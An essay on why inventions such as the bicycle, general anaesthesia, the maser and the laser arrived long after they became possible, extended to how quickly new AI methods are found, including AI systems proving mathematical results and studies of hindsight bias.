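In another Roots of Progress essay, *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”*, Crawford argues that anyone who thinks an invention could have come much earlier has to examine every part, material and manufacturing process, and show that none of them was holding it back. A general resemblance to something older isn't enough. For example, one analysis that Crawford found puts the torque of Watt's engine at a quarter of a million times that of the small steam-driven spinning ball that Hero of Alexandria described in the first century. That difference weakens the argument, which some people make from Hero's device, that the Romans could have had steam power.

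Naval signalling shows how easily people can overlook a prerequisite for an invention. Navies clearly needed to send messages between ships, and flags are ancient, yet flag-based systems came into use only in the late 1700s. This puzzled Crawford until the historian Anton Howes pointed out that sailors needed telescopes on board to make out the flags at a distance. The wait should therefore be counted from when ships could carry telescopes, which was much later than the invention of flags.

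To show that an invention had to wait for a particular part, Crawford wants evidence that people were already trying to build it without that part. His best case is the electronic computer. Armies badly wanted fast calculation during the Second World War, and engineers had built several machines using slower technology. ENIAC, completed in 1945, used vacuum tubes and multiplied over 2,000 times faster than the Harvard Mark I, which used relays. Crawford is therefore confident that nobody could have built a practical computer before the vacuum tube amplifier of 1907. He is less sure why it took another 38 years. ENIAC had more than 17,000 tubes, so engineers may have had to wait for more reliable ones, or they may only have lacked an insight.

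A reader objected that Crawford's model can explain any delay by appealing to social conditions, so no evidence could count against it. This objection applies most to the market condition, because whenever an idea went unused, someone can say that nobody wanted it. Looking for signs of demand from before the invention, such as people paying for poor substitutes, addresses this problem.

### The bicycle

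Karl Drais, a forester in Baden, demonstrated a two-wheeled machine in Mannheim in June 1817. He sat between the wheels, steered the front one and pushed against the ground with his feet. According to IEEE Spectrum, he covered nearly 16 kilometres in little more than an hour, faster than a typical horse-drawn carriage. The machine was made of wood with iron tyres, both of which the Romans had, so it seems the bicycle could have been built about 2,000 years earlier.

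Inventors spent some of that time on the wrong design. According to Crawford's history of the bicycle, they had been interested in human-powered vehicles since at least the early 1400s, but they all copied the carriage. Jacques Ozanam published a design in 1696 in which one person steered while another worked treadles. An inventor in London reached six miles an hour in 1774, and Jean-Pierre Blanchard drove his own human-powered carriage from Paris to Versailles. Drais himself built four-wheeled vehicles from 1813, four years before he tried two wheels. Crawford thinks the carriages were too large and heavy. These inventors worked toward a human-powered vehicle for centuries, so lack of interest doesn't explain the delay.

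The draisine may also have contained a part newer than its wood and iron. Nick Szabo, a reader of Crawford's essay, pointed out that it reportedly had brass bearings to reduce friction. Crawford calls them ball bearings in one place and simply brass bearings in another. Ball bearings are a much later technology, so if the draisine had them and was useless without them, it became possible many centuries later than its other materials suggest. Plain brass sleeves would move the date much less. Crawford's standard covers minor parts because even small ones like these can change the date.

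After Drais, the delay looks like a series of shorter ones. His machine was a fad in 1818 and 1819 but lost popularity because riders got hurt and pedestrians resented them. By the 1860s, makers had attached pedals directly to the front wheel, so each turn of the pedals turned the wheel once and, with a wheel 0.7 metres across, moved the rider 2.2 metres. To increase that distance, they enlarged the wheel to as much as 1.5 metres, which gave 4.7 metres per turn but left the rider high up and likely to fall over the front. With a 3:1 chain drive, the small wheel travels 6.6 metres per turn of the pedals. John Starley and William Sutton sold a bicycle of this kind from 1885, and John Dunlop's inflatable tyres followed in 1888.

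IEEE Spectrum treats the bicycle's delay as real, partly because engineers had been building locomotives, which are far more complicated, since 1829. But a locomotive can be heavy and expensive, while a bicycle needs a chain and gears that are light, accurate and cheap. Metal frames, wire-spoked wheels and solid rubber tyres were in use by about 1870, and inventors tried various chain-like drives during the 1870s. If light metal parts were the last precondition, the modern bicycle came perhaps 15 years after it became possible. The first cars, which needed similar metalworking skills, appeared within a year of Starley and Sutton's bicycle.

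In 2019 Crawford leaned towards general economic and cultural explanations for the bicycle's late arrival. He has since written that the delay no longer surprises him, because materials, manufacturing and the size of the market explain it fairly well. The hardest part to explain with these factors is the gap of roughly 40 years between the draisine and pedals, since pedals can go on a wooden machine. That gap is still within the several decades of delay he allows for the period.

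### General anaesthesia

Anaesthesia holds up better as an example of a long wait. Paracelsus, a Swiss physician, described the effects of ether on animals in 1540, according to the Australian Society of Anaesthetists. Chemists isolated nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, in 1772. Humphry Davy began breathing it in 1799 and noticed that it relieved his toothache. In his 1800 book on the gas, he suggested that it "may probably be used with advantage during surgical operations" that did not involve much bleeding. Surgeons continued to operate on conscious patients for another 40 years.

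During those decades, thousands of people experienced the gases' effects firsthand. Travelling lecturers gave laughing-gas shows, and young people inhaled ether at parties called frolics. Guests bruised themselves or even broke bones and felt nothing until later. Invention & Technology's *How Nobody Invented Anesthesia* reports that one lecturer was the teenage Samuel Colt, who toured as "Dr. Coult" before becoming known for his revolvers.

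The first successes came close together. In January 1842 William Clarke, a medical student, gave ether to a classmate's sister for a tooth extraction, but his teacher discouraged further attempts. That March, Crawford Long, a doctor in rural Georgia who had presided over ether frolics, used it while removing a tumour from a patient's neck. He told nobody beyond his own area and published only in December 1849. Horace Wells, a dentist, got the idea at a laughing-gas show in December 1844, when a volunteer skinned his legs without noticing. Wells demonstrated the gas at Massachusetts General Hospital the next month, but the patient groaned, and the students jeered Wells out of the room. In October 1846 another dentist, William Morton, used ether successfully at the same hospital. Within a year surgeons in many countries were using it.

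Chemists made ether by distilling alcohol with sulphuric acid, and Long used the same substance his neighbours were inhaling for fun, so there is a strong case that a missing material did not cause the delay. It is less clear whether the equipment was good enough. Wright (2015) says in *What If Beddoes & Davy Had Attempted Surgical Anesthesia In 1799?* that Davy's apparatus of silk, wood and leather would not have stood up to daily use in surgery. Davy was also working with nitrous oxide, which gives a lighter sleep than ether. But the parts available in 1800 were enough for a first demonstration, since Wells had a tooth pulled painlessly using a bag of the gas.

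There was demand for surgical anesthesia for at least the last decade of the delay, and probably longer, while people were inhaling ether at parties. Historians have suggested that people of the period thought surgical pain was unavoidable, or even necessary, but patients dreaded it, and some killed themselves rather than face an operation. By the 1830s surgeons were also using mesmerism, an early form of hypnosis, which took between 45 minutes and 24 hours to produce a trance and often failed. Doctors who would go to that much trouble wanted something better.

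The more likely explanation is that nobody had both the knowledge and a reason to use it. Beddoes was a physician when surgery was a separate, lower-status trade, and he hoped the gases would cure lung disease. Davy preferred chemistry and soon left for London. Their experiments had also become a public joke, partly because of Beddoes's radical politics. Surgeons made their reputations by working fast. Dentists had a more direct interest, because a patient who feared the pain could go home, and three of the four early attempts involved teeth. According to one account, Morton turned to ether when he was about to lose a profitable job because the patient feared the pain.

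Wright doubts that an earlier attempt would necessarily have brought anaesthesia into use sooner. Opponents would have seized on any failure, as they did with Wells, and the episode might have frightened other surgeons away.

Counting from Davy's book, the search took 42 years, and development, including Long's silence, took another four and a half. The idea was in print the whole time, on page 556. A search can take a long time even after the answer is published, because other people still have to recognize it as worth trying. Crawford considers a wait of 42 years normal for the 19th century, but anaesthesia is unusual because the need was so great and so little was missing.

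### A list of 166 waiting times

Two case studies cannot show how common such delays are, and choosing cases because they look strange will turn up too many long delays. In 2026 Brian Potter, who writes the engineering newsletter Construction Physics, took a more systematic approach by giving a list of 190 inventions to Claude Opus 4.7, a language model made by Anthropic. For each invention, he asked the model to estimate the earliest date at which a skilled team could plausibly have built it within five years, and when doing so would have become straightforward. The model produced dates for 166 of the inventions.

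For 64% of them, the earliest plausible date was within 50 years of the real one. For 90%, the earliest straightforward date was. Thirty inventions waited more than a century. That must be measured from the plausible date, because only about 17 waited even 50 years from the straightforward one. Converting the percentages to counts gives this approximate distribution:

| Wait from the earliest plausible date | Inventions | Share |
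|---|---|---|
| 50 years or less | 106 | 64% |
| 50 to 100 years | 30 | 18% |
| More than 100 years | 30 | 18% |

Waits were much shorter after 1900. Of the 60 inventions made since then, 75% came within ten years of their straightforward date. This fits Crawford's impression that gaps of several decades have almost disappeared now that companies, universities and investors pay people to look for new products.

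Tabarrok discussed the results in the second part of Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time*, in May 2026, and found them reassuring. His example of a typical case is the aeroplane. It needed an engine that was powerful for its weight, which became available around 1880, so the earliest feasible date was the late 1880s. The Wright brothers flew about 15 years later, in 1903. The longest waits were for the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete, followed closely by canning and the Jacquard loom. The first stethoscope, which the French doctor René Laennec made in 1816, was a rolled-up sheet of paper.

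### How far to trust the dates

The totals depend on how the model judged each invention. Potter published the full prompt and the model's output for every one, so anyone who knows a technology's history can check its dates.

The most important choice is what the imaginary team has to deliver. For anaesthesia, a working example could be one painless tooth extraction, which was possible by 1800. A practically useful version has to work reliably on patient after patient, which might push the date to the 1820s or later, depending on the equipment. Drais's machine was a working example of a bicycle, but few people would have called it practically useful. Crawford would count only the practical version, so his waits would be shorter than ones that start at the first working example. The 64% and the 90% probably reflect some of the same uncertainty, since an invention could be plausible for decades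 before it was straightforward.

The date given for an invention can also vary. Revolvers are associated with Colt in the 1830s, but Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* traces guns of that type to the 1500s. If the list uses Colt's date, the model may calculate a three-century wait for a weapon that gunsmiths had already made.

Hindsight can also mislead the model about when an invention became possible. The model was trained on histories of these inventions, and a history usually explains an invention by describing the advances just before it. The model may therefore treat those advances as preconditions when an older substitute would have worked, and set the possible date too late. It can also set the date too early. Isegoria's *Every physical element of Edison’s 1877 tinfoil phonograph was within reach* (September 2025) quotes ChatGPT's estimate of when people who understood the principle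 could first have built a phonograph. ChatGPT put it near the end of the 15th century, almost 400 years before Edison, and cited a 1483 drawing of a screw-cutting lathe, along with beeswax and thin diaphragms.

That answer may be right, but it doesn't meet Crawford's standard, because it names a part for each function without showing that the parts would work together well enough for a listener to recognize a voice. The question also gives the inventors the idea in advance, as does any thought experiment about a team that knows what it is supposed to build. This is a reasonable way to estimate when an invention became possible, because the rest of the wait then counts as search time, but it doesn't show how hard the idea was to think of. Reading history backwards and overlooking small parts cause errors in opposite directions, and there's no good reason to expect them to cancel.

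The 24 inventions without dates matter less, because most inventions on the list waited less than a century whether or not these did. If none of the 24 waited more than a century, the share that did would be 30 out of 190, or 16%. If all of them did, it would be 28%.

Like the six machine-learning methods, the inventions on the list all succeeded, which is a more serious source of bias. Suppose that ten new methods become possible every year for ten years, and that inventors find each one at a constant rate of 10% a year, so that the average wait is ten years. A list made at the end of the decade would include about 37 of the 100 methods, with an average wait of only 2.8 years. The other 63 would be missing because nobody had discovered them yet. The list would make the average wait look less than a third as long as it is, even though every entry was correct.

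This bias is worst for recent inventions, which are the most useful for forecasting AI. Some of the drop in waiting times after 1900 is probably real, because much more research is done now. But ideas that became possible in the 1990s can appear on a list made in 2026 only if they waited less than about 36 years. A later list may include others from that decade that waited longer.

### Forecasting with a long tail

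Most of the waits on Potter's list are fairly short and a minority are extremely long, so the average is a poor guide to the typical wait. Suppose, for illustration, that the 106 shortest waits average 20 years, the next 30 average 75 years and the 30 longest average 300 years. The overall average is then about 81 years, although nearly two thirds of the inventions took 50 years or less. The 30 longest waits would make up two thirds of the total. A forecaster who used the average would expect too long a wait for most newly possible methods and far too short a wait for a few.

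In this distribution, a long wait is weak evidence of a longer one to come. Inventors made 64% of the inventions within 50 years of the plausible date, and about half of the remaining 60 in the next 50 years. That works out to a steady rate of about 2.0% of the remaining inventions a year in the first period and 1.4% in the second. The rate falls because people make the easy inventions early, leaving those that nobody is looking for or that need an unusual combination of knowledge. The true fall is probably steeper, because the count leaves out inventions that nobody has made yet.

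Fifty-year periods are too coarse for forecasting AI, where the disputed search time for reasoning models was at most about 15 months. The figures for the period after 1900 are more relevant and can supply a rough starting probability. About 15 of the 60 inventions from that period came more than ten years after they would have been straightforward. Rectified linear units would belong in that group, since they took 23 years from the time researchers could have tried them.

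If most inventions follow soon after their last precondition, a forecaster should put a lot of effort into identifying it. This is difficult even in hindsight. Crawford had the finished bicycle and two centuries of records to work from, and still missed the bearings until a reader told him. He also overlooked the telescopes that naval flag signalling depended on. Someone listing the preconditions of a method that does not exist yet has much less to go on, and will probably leave something out. The forecast date will then be too early, because the method will look possible before it is.

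## How ideas are searched for and found

After a method's last precondition is in place, somebody still has to find the method. Most new methods combine older ones. The transformer combined three techniques that researchers had published separately, and reinforcement learning for reasoning combined a strong base model with an automatic check and an existing training rule. The search can take years, partly because there are so many possible combinations.

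### Counting the combinations

Someone who knows 100 techniques can choose two of them in 4,950 ways and three in 161,700 ways. Nobody ever tries most of these combinations. A field that tested 500 random triples a year would take 323 years on average to test a particular one.

Researchers don't pick at random, and their judgement largely determines how long the search takes. If experience lets them dismiss 99% of the three-idea combinations, 1,617 remain and the average wait is a little over three years. But they can also dismiss the right one. Many people lost faith in reinforcement learning after GPT-3, and anyone who ruled out every combination containing it would never have found o1's method among the rest. If bugs and bad settings mean that a sound method works on only one attempt in five, the average wait grows from three years to 16.

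A list of techniques leaves out how they were applied. DeepMind in 2022 and DeepSeek in 2025 used essentially the same combination of techniques, but DeepSeek set harder problems and allowed much longer answers, and its gains were far larger.

Each new technique enlarges the search by creating combinations that nobody could have tried before. If 100 techniques already exist, the 101st adds 100 pairs and 4,950 triples. GPT-3 was one such technique, and within weeks of its release users had combined it with a common teaching practice by asking it to show its working.

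### The maser

One person who knew all 100 techniques could try all 4,950 pairs. But if physicists know 50 of the techniques and engineers know the other 50, 2,500 of the pairs contain one technique from each field, and neither group can try those alone. The maser, the microwave forerunner of the laser, was such a combination.

Some molecules can be in either a low or a high energy state. Radiation of the right frequency makes a molecule in the low state absorb energy, and makes one in the high state give up its energy as more of the same radiation. Einstein described the second process, stimulated emission, in 1916. It could amplify a signal, except that a gas at temperature $T$ always has more molecules in the low state:

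$$\frac{N_{\text{high}}}{N_{\text{low}}}=e^{-h\nu/kT}$$

Here $\nu$ is the frequency, and $h$ and $k$ are Planck's and Boltzmann's constants. Ammonia responds to microwaves of about 24 billion cycles a second, and at that frequency the ratio is 0.996 at room temperature. The gas therefore absorbs slightly more than it emits. Heating it brings the ratio closer to 1 but never above it.

Charles Townes had himself pointed out this limit in a memo at Bell Labs. In 1951, by then at Columbia University, he realized that it applies only to a gas in thermal equilibrium. He could send a beam of ammonia through a device that separated out the molecules in the high-energy state, then pass those into a metal cavity tuned to their frequency. Radiation trapped in the cavity would keep triggering more emission. Two younger colleagues, James Gordon and Herbert Zeiger, had the whole apparatus working by 1954.

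In *Surprise and Sociology in Multi-Disciplinary Sciences* (1993), Townes said that none of the individual ideas was new. Engineers knew all about resonant cavities and amplifiers but had never heard of stimulated emission, while physicists in the field knew about stimulated emission but took little interest in amplifiers. Townes had worked in both fields because Bell Labs had assigned him to radar during the war. Invention & Technology's *Amazing Light* credits wartime radar research with forcing many other physicists to learn electrical engineering, and afterwards they could use surplus radar equipment for free.

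Being near the right people also helped Townes. The laboratory next to his worked on molecular beams, and a month before he had his idea he heard Wolfgang Paul give a talk on a better way to focus them.

Niels Bohr and John von Neumann still objected to Townes's idea because they thought the molecules spent too little time in the cavity to produce such a precise frequency. An engineer would have known that enough amplification and feedback sharpen the frequency. Von Neumann argued the point at a cocktail party, then came back about 15 minutes later to say that Townes was right.

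In *Development of the physics of microwaves* (2010), Townes recalled that two years into the work Isidor Rabi and Polykarp Kusch, the past and present heads of his department, came to his laboratory and told him to stop wasting the department's money. General Electric also told a friend of Townes to drop microwave spectroscopy, the study of molecules with microwaves, and RCA and Westinghouse closed their programmes.

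It is hard to say when the maser first became possible, and so how long the search for it took. According to the Lindau Nobel Mediatheque, many who worked on the maser said it could have been invented in the 1920s, 30s or 40s, since the last piece of physics it needed dated from 1916. Siegman (2006), in *Einstein, masers, and lasers*, doubts that physicists of Einstein's day knew much about feedback or about amplifying a wave while keeping its form. Vacuum tubes were barely in use then. Whinnery, in *Interactions Between the Science and Technology of Lasers*, says the maser drew on microwave sources and detectors from wartime radar. If it could not have been built without them, the search took only about six years.

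The laser is a better case of a long search. Whinnery thinks the technology of the 1930s was good enough for some kinds, such as the helium-neon laser, which Bell Labs first operated in December 1960. The search took over 20 years, though the device is simpler than most masers. Whinnery attributes the delay partly to psychology. Every step to a higher radio frequency had been hard, so people assumed that the step to light would be harder still. When Townes did the calculation, he found that going straight to visible light was no harder than going to the far infrared. He still lacked a good way to select one pattern of light waves. His brother-in-law, Arthur Schawlow, suggested a pair of parallel mirrors, which spectroscopists had long used and which Townes knew well but had not thought of using.

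### The adjacent possible

The biologist Stuart Kauffman used the phrase "the adjacent possible" for everything one step away from what already exists. In 2018 Kauffman, Roger Koppl and two co-authors turned it into an equation for the growth of technology, and in 2023 a larger group gave the standard account of that equation in *Explaining Technology*. The economist Arthur Diamond (2026), in *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps*, sets out their model and then attacks it. With $M$ for the number of kinds of goods, the equation is

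$$M_t = M_{t-1} + P\sum_{i=1}^{4}\alpha_i\binom{M_{t-1}}{i}$$

The bracket is the number of ways to choose $i$ goods from those that exist, $\alpha_i$ is the share of those combinations that are plausible, and $P$ is the chance that a plausible one becomes a useful new good in a given period. Koppl et al. set $P$ at 0.0006 and the four shares at 2.8%, 0.7%, 0.3% and 0.2%.

With 10 goods, these values produce one new good about every 1,260 periods. With 100 goods they produce more than four per period, and with 200 goods about 70. Growth in the model is therefore nearly flat for a very long time and then explodes, which roughly matches economic history. The model's creators concluded that the Industrial Revolution was inevitable.

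Diamond objects that the model's creators chose its numbers to get this shape. A good fit is poor evidence for a model when its settings were picked to fit. The model also limits combinations to four parts, although a pencil has at least five. This limit matters a great deal, because if the formula behind the shares extended to five parts, five-part combinations alone would add about 50 goods a period at $M$ = 100.

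Diamond also objects that $P$ and the shares are constants, as if nothing people did could change them. In the year 1000 China had more technology and more people than England, yet the Industrial Revolution began in England. North and South Korea had access to the same technology in 1945, and their economies have since diverged enormously. Diamond attributes such differences to property rights, regulation and respect for entrepreneurs. The Korean comparison is strong evidence that societies use the same possibilities at very different speeds. It is weaker evidence about how quickly people find ideas, because poor countries can also fail to adopt what others have found, and Diamond distinguishes inventing a product from bringing it to market.

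His account of the potter Josiah Wedgwood bears more directly on preconditions. In the 1760s Wedgwood could make better pottery, but it broke on England's bad roads, so he raised money for a new road and became treasurer of a canal company. A forecaster who assumes preconditions arrive on their own schedule will miss cases like this, where the person who needs them helps create them. Large AI laboratories are in a good position to do the same because they build their own chips, software and base models.

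The adjacent possible is still a reasonable name for the ideas whose preconditions exist, but the number of such ideas cannot by itself determine how fast people find them. The laser's parts were available for decades before anyone built one.

### Finding the same thing twice

Townes, Joseph Weber at the University of Maryland, and Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov in the Soviet Union independently had much the same idea for the maser at around the same time. All of them were microwave spectroscopists. In 1962 four American groups announced lasers made from the semiconductor gallium arsenide.

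In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, and asked whether inventions are inevitable. Robert Merton argued in 1961 that simultaneous discovery is the normal pattern. He thought that for many discoveries that seem to be one person's work, others were close to the same result and stopped when they read the announcement.

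Derek de Solla Price offered a simpler explanation in 1963. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded men reaching up into a tree with 1,000 ripe apples. Some hands close on the same apple, and some apples stay on the tree. If searchers find each ripe idea $\mu$ times on average, and do so independently, the chance that they find a given idea exactly $k$ times follows the Poisson distribution:

$$P(k)=\frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}$$

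With $\mu$ = 1, searchers miss 37% of the ideas in that period, find 37% once, and find 26% more than once. Of the ideas they find at all, 26 ÷ 63, or about 42%, are therefore repeats. Price compared these proportions with a list of 264 multiple discoveries that Merton had compiled with Elinor Barber:

| Number of discoverers | Expected among 1,000 ideas, $\mu$ = 1 | Merton and Barber's list |
|---|---|---|
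| 0 | 368 | Unknown |
| 1 | 368 | Not listed |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | Under 1 | 11 |

The match is very good for pairs, triples and quadruples. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later fitted the same kind of model to a longer list of 579 cases and got a mean nearer 0.8. He concluded that chance can produce this many repeats without any idea being inevitable. If he is right, many ripe ideas could go unfound even when simultaneous discovery is common. If the mean stays at 1 in each period, 14% of ideas remain unfound after two periods and 5% after three.

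The bottom row fits badly. If every idea were equally easy to find, far fewer than eleven discoveries would have six or more discoverers, so some ideas must attract much more searching than others.

Lists of discoveries made independently by several people probably overcount them. Compilers often treat related but different results as the same discovery, and they cannot always tell whether a later discoverer had heard of an earlier one. Physics Today's *The birth of the laser* quotes the historian Hugh Aitken, who blamed patent law for the habit of seeing invention as a single act when it is a long process with many contributors. A compiler who must pick one date for each inventor can easily pick dates that coincide.

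Overcounting repeats also affects the estimate of missed ideas. In a Poisson distribution the ratio of triples to pairs is $\mu/3$, so Merton and Barber's 51 triples and 179 pairs imply a mean of 0.85. If one of the three people in half the triples had really found something else, there would be about 25 triples and 205 pairs, and the mean would be 0.37. Searchers would then miss 69% of ripe ideas in the period, and only 17% of the ideas they found would be repeats. Including the people who gave up, as Merton pointed out, would raise the mean, but nobody can count them. The 37% is best taken as a sign that the unfound share is large.

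DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 look like a classic case of simultaneous independent discovery. The companies published within days of each other in January 2025, and their models scored similarly on AIME, with 79.8% for R1 and 77.5% for Kimi. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, Du and colleagues, 2025) reported that earlier published work had not produced competitive results. Its own training recipe was simple, with no tree search, no second model to predict rewards and no judge of individual steps. DeepSeek also used none of these to train R1-Zero.

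These were not independent discoveries in Merton's sense, because both teams had known since September that o1 worked, though not how. Their agreement is good evidence that a team with a strong model and confidence in the result would naturally try the simple recipe. It is weak evidence that the recipe was easy to find before o1, because OpenAI may have had the method working for ten months before it announced o1, and no other company is known to have found it in that time.

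### Where researchers look

When attention is uneven, searchers miss more ideas and repeat more discoveries. In the Poisson model with an average of one discovery per ripe idea, searchers miss 37% of ideas and find 42% of the discovered ones more than once. If half the ideas are fashionable, with a mean of 1.8 discoveries, and the other half are unfashionable, with a mean of 0.2, those shares rise to 49% and 55% for the same total effort.

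Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) found in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* that research attention in computer science has become more uneven. They analysed 7.2 million papers from 1990 to 2025, took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract, and measured how unequally papers were spread across these keywords. Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which is 0 for perfect equality and close to 1 for extreme concentration. It was flat until 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 by 2025. Over the same period, AI's share of computer-science papers rose from 40% to over 55%.

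A growing field may look more concentrated simply because it has more papers, but computer science grew for decades before 2017 without becoming more concentrated. Growth in computing power and investment is a more serious alternative explanation, since it coincided with the transformer and would have drawn people in even without it.

Lu and colleagues also tracked 918,862 moves by researchers between AI, computer systems and theory over 36 years, and found that 53.8% ended in AI. Many of the other 46.2% may have been moves out of AI, so the net gain could be as small as about 70,000 moves. AI still gained people in every year.

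Lu and colleagues' boldest claim is that each breakthrough uses up the ideas from which the next one would come. They count a noun as an idea once it appears in at least ten papers in two consecutive years, and as dead after three years below that level. New ideas became more common after AlexNet (Krizhevsky's 2012 image network) and after the transformer, then rarer. The number of active ideas later fell below the ceiling of a fitted growth curve, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. The researchers found a similar cycle in structural biology after two breakthroughs there. They say too little time has passed since large language models arrived for a definite conclusion.

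Popular AI (2026), in *Study of 7.2 million papers*, points out that nouns are an imperfect measure of ideas, because researchers can describe a new method in old words and a fashionable term can spread without any discovery behind it. Much industrial research also never appears in papers, so the data would not include o1's training, for example.

The word "exhaustion" is also misleading because an idea does not vanish when people stop writing about it. Neural networks were unfashionable for most of the 1970s and much of the 1990s, but the papers were still available when computers became powerful enough. When research is concentrated, fewer people know the neglected techniques well enough to combine them, so the search takes longer. A searcher who had read everything could still use them.

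### AI systems as searchers

Large language models are trained on nearly everything people have written, and in 2026 they began to find mathematical results that people had missed. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, counts hundreds of important ones and describes how quickly the models improved. In 2024 they could barely solve problems from high-school competitions. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026 they were solving open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and by October an OpenAI system had settled the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow in 88 hours.

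Some of these results are very strong evidence of slow search. For several of the Erdős problems, either nobody had seriously tried or a similar solution was already in the literature. These problems could have been solved much earlier if someone had made the connection. The evidence is less clear for problems that leading mathematicians had attacked for decades. Such a proof may have been within human reach all along, or it may have needed more persistence than any person has, in which case the AI system was itself the missing precondition. Nobody knows how many findable results are left, and the number of proofs so far is not enough to work it out.

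AI systems also repeat each other's discoveries. In his November 2026 post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Scott Aaronson reported that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s, on the same day. Both companies were presumably working through lists of famous problems, so the coincidence reflects their choice of problems as much as how ready this one was to be solved.

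Patel argues that AI research will go the same way, and sooner than people expect. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, had objected that AI systems prove theorems but show little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replies that this matters less for AI research than for mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand, so they value a new concept more than a list of settled conjectures. AI companies want recipes that make models better, even if nobody understands them. Trying thousands of combinations would therefore work very well in machine learning.

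Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, has a half-finished essay on how someone could have invented the transformer two years early. That would mean mid-2015, before layer normalization and residual connections were published, so a first working version would have had to omit or replace them. If Douglas is right, the transformer took longer to find than the publication dates of its components suggest.

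The comparison with mathematics is weak in one respect, because ideas in AI are harder to check. A computer can check a formal proof with very little computation, but testing R1-Zero's recipe took hundreds of chips for more than a week. A failed test may also only mean there was a bug or the scale was too small.

In the earlier example, searching the 1,617 plausible triples took 16 years at 500 tests a year, with one in five attempts at a sound method succeeding. If AI agents ran 5,000 tests a year and got a sound method working half the time, the average wait would fall to about eight months. Part of the gain comes from running more tests and part from better engineering, but the extra tests are possible only if each one needs little enough computing to run on the available chips.

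There is already evidence that research inside AI companies has sped up. Patel reports that METR staff spent three months embedded at Anthropic and concluded in November 2026 that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier. They attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI. Taken literally, that means Anthropic would have been less than 1.5 times as fast as a year earlier without AI. METR had been skeptical of earlier evidence. Its May review of a previous Anthropic report (METR, 2026) found that an employee survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the framing was flawed and people have difficulty judging their own speed-up. The November result is therefore more persuasive than the companies' own figures, such as OpenAI's report that its heaviest AI users went from spending about $1,000 a day on coding agents to over $7,000 during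 the summer. Those figures measure how much researchers use AI, and heavy use may produce little progress.

Progress on well-scoped tasks comes mostly from developing and testing ideas that someone has already had. Two experiments in 2026 studied the choice of experiments separately from the choice of projects. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave eight open-ended AI research tasks to Claude Opus 5.5, which designed the experiments and drew the conclusions while a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by 24 recruited experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

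In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time (about 55 pairs), compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time, so even the best model was hard to tell from guessing. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models, and two scored near chance and one below it.

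The two results are compatible. *TasteVal* fixed the task, and the model had to find an efficient way to reach an answer. *TASTE* tested judgements about which task was worth doing, and the only standard was the opinion of experts, who disagreed with each other about a quarter of the time. Models may be learning something that the labels do not capture, but nobody has shown that yet.

### Choosing what to look for

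In November 2026, Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which graded six recent models on tasks drawn from its employees' work. None met Epoch AI's standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious fault when a model has to judge its own discoveries.

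Most new methods come from recombining existing ideas, so reusing them is not always a weakness. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects AI systems to be superhuman at linking neglected sub-fields and engineering large training runs. He thinks they could automate research on model architecture and data selection within two or three years, if the aim is to improve the current kind of model. He does not expect this to make models dramatically different in nature. When engineering takes little effort, good ideas become more valuable than good execution, and Lambert thinks people will still have to supply those ideas.

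Lambert wrote in early October, before the last of the year's big proofs, and he may have underestimated how far recombination goes. But his distinction still holds, because mathematicians had already written down the problems that the proofs solved. Alec Radford's decision to train models to predict the next token, which was Charlie O'Neill's example, was different because it set a new goal. Others could then optimize for that goal for years.

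Townes made the same point about the laser. Nobody who wanted a brighter light would have started by studying how microwaves interact with molecules. A sensible director would have asked General Electric, which might have doubled the brightness of its lamps, while the laser raised brightness about a billionfold. Surgeons also came to use the laser to reattach retinas, which Townes could not have planned because he did not know what a detached retina was.

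Reinforcement learning for reasoning falls between these cases. The target existed from October 2021, when OpenAI released the GSM8K benchmark, and an AI searcher with enough chips would surely have tried training on final answers. But learned judges did better in DeepMind's 2022 comparison, so a searcher that followed the best score would have kept improving them, as people did. To find o1's method, it would also have needed harder problems, much longer answers and a reason to keep training on final answers despite the worse results.

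## How hindsight bias makes past ideas look obvious

By the time Thane Ruthenis asked why nobody had built o1 in 2022, o1 had come out and everyone could see that it worked. Patent courts face a similar difficulty, because they often have to decide, years after an invention, whether it was obvious at the time. Psychologists and legal scholars have measured how much knowing the answer changes people's judgement. Their results give some idea of how much to discount a claim that a breakthrough was obvious.

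### Fischhoff's experiments

In 1814 the British in India went to war with the Gurkhas of Nepal. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel a 150-word account of the campaign and asked how likely each of four outcomes was, given the facts in the account. One group read only the account. Four other groups read the same account with an extra sentence that reported one of the outcomes as the true one. Each group got a different outcome, so three of the four reports were false. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* appeared in 1975, and a health-care journal reprinted it in 2003. These are the average probabilities from one set of 100 students:

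| Outcome | Students who read no outcome | Students who read that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

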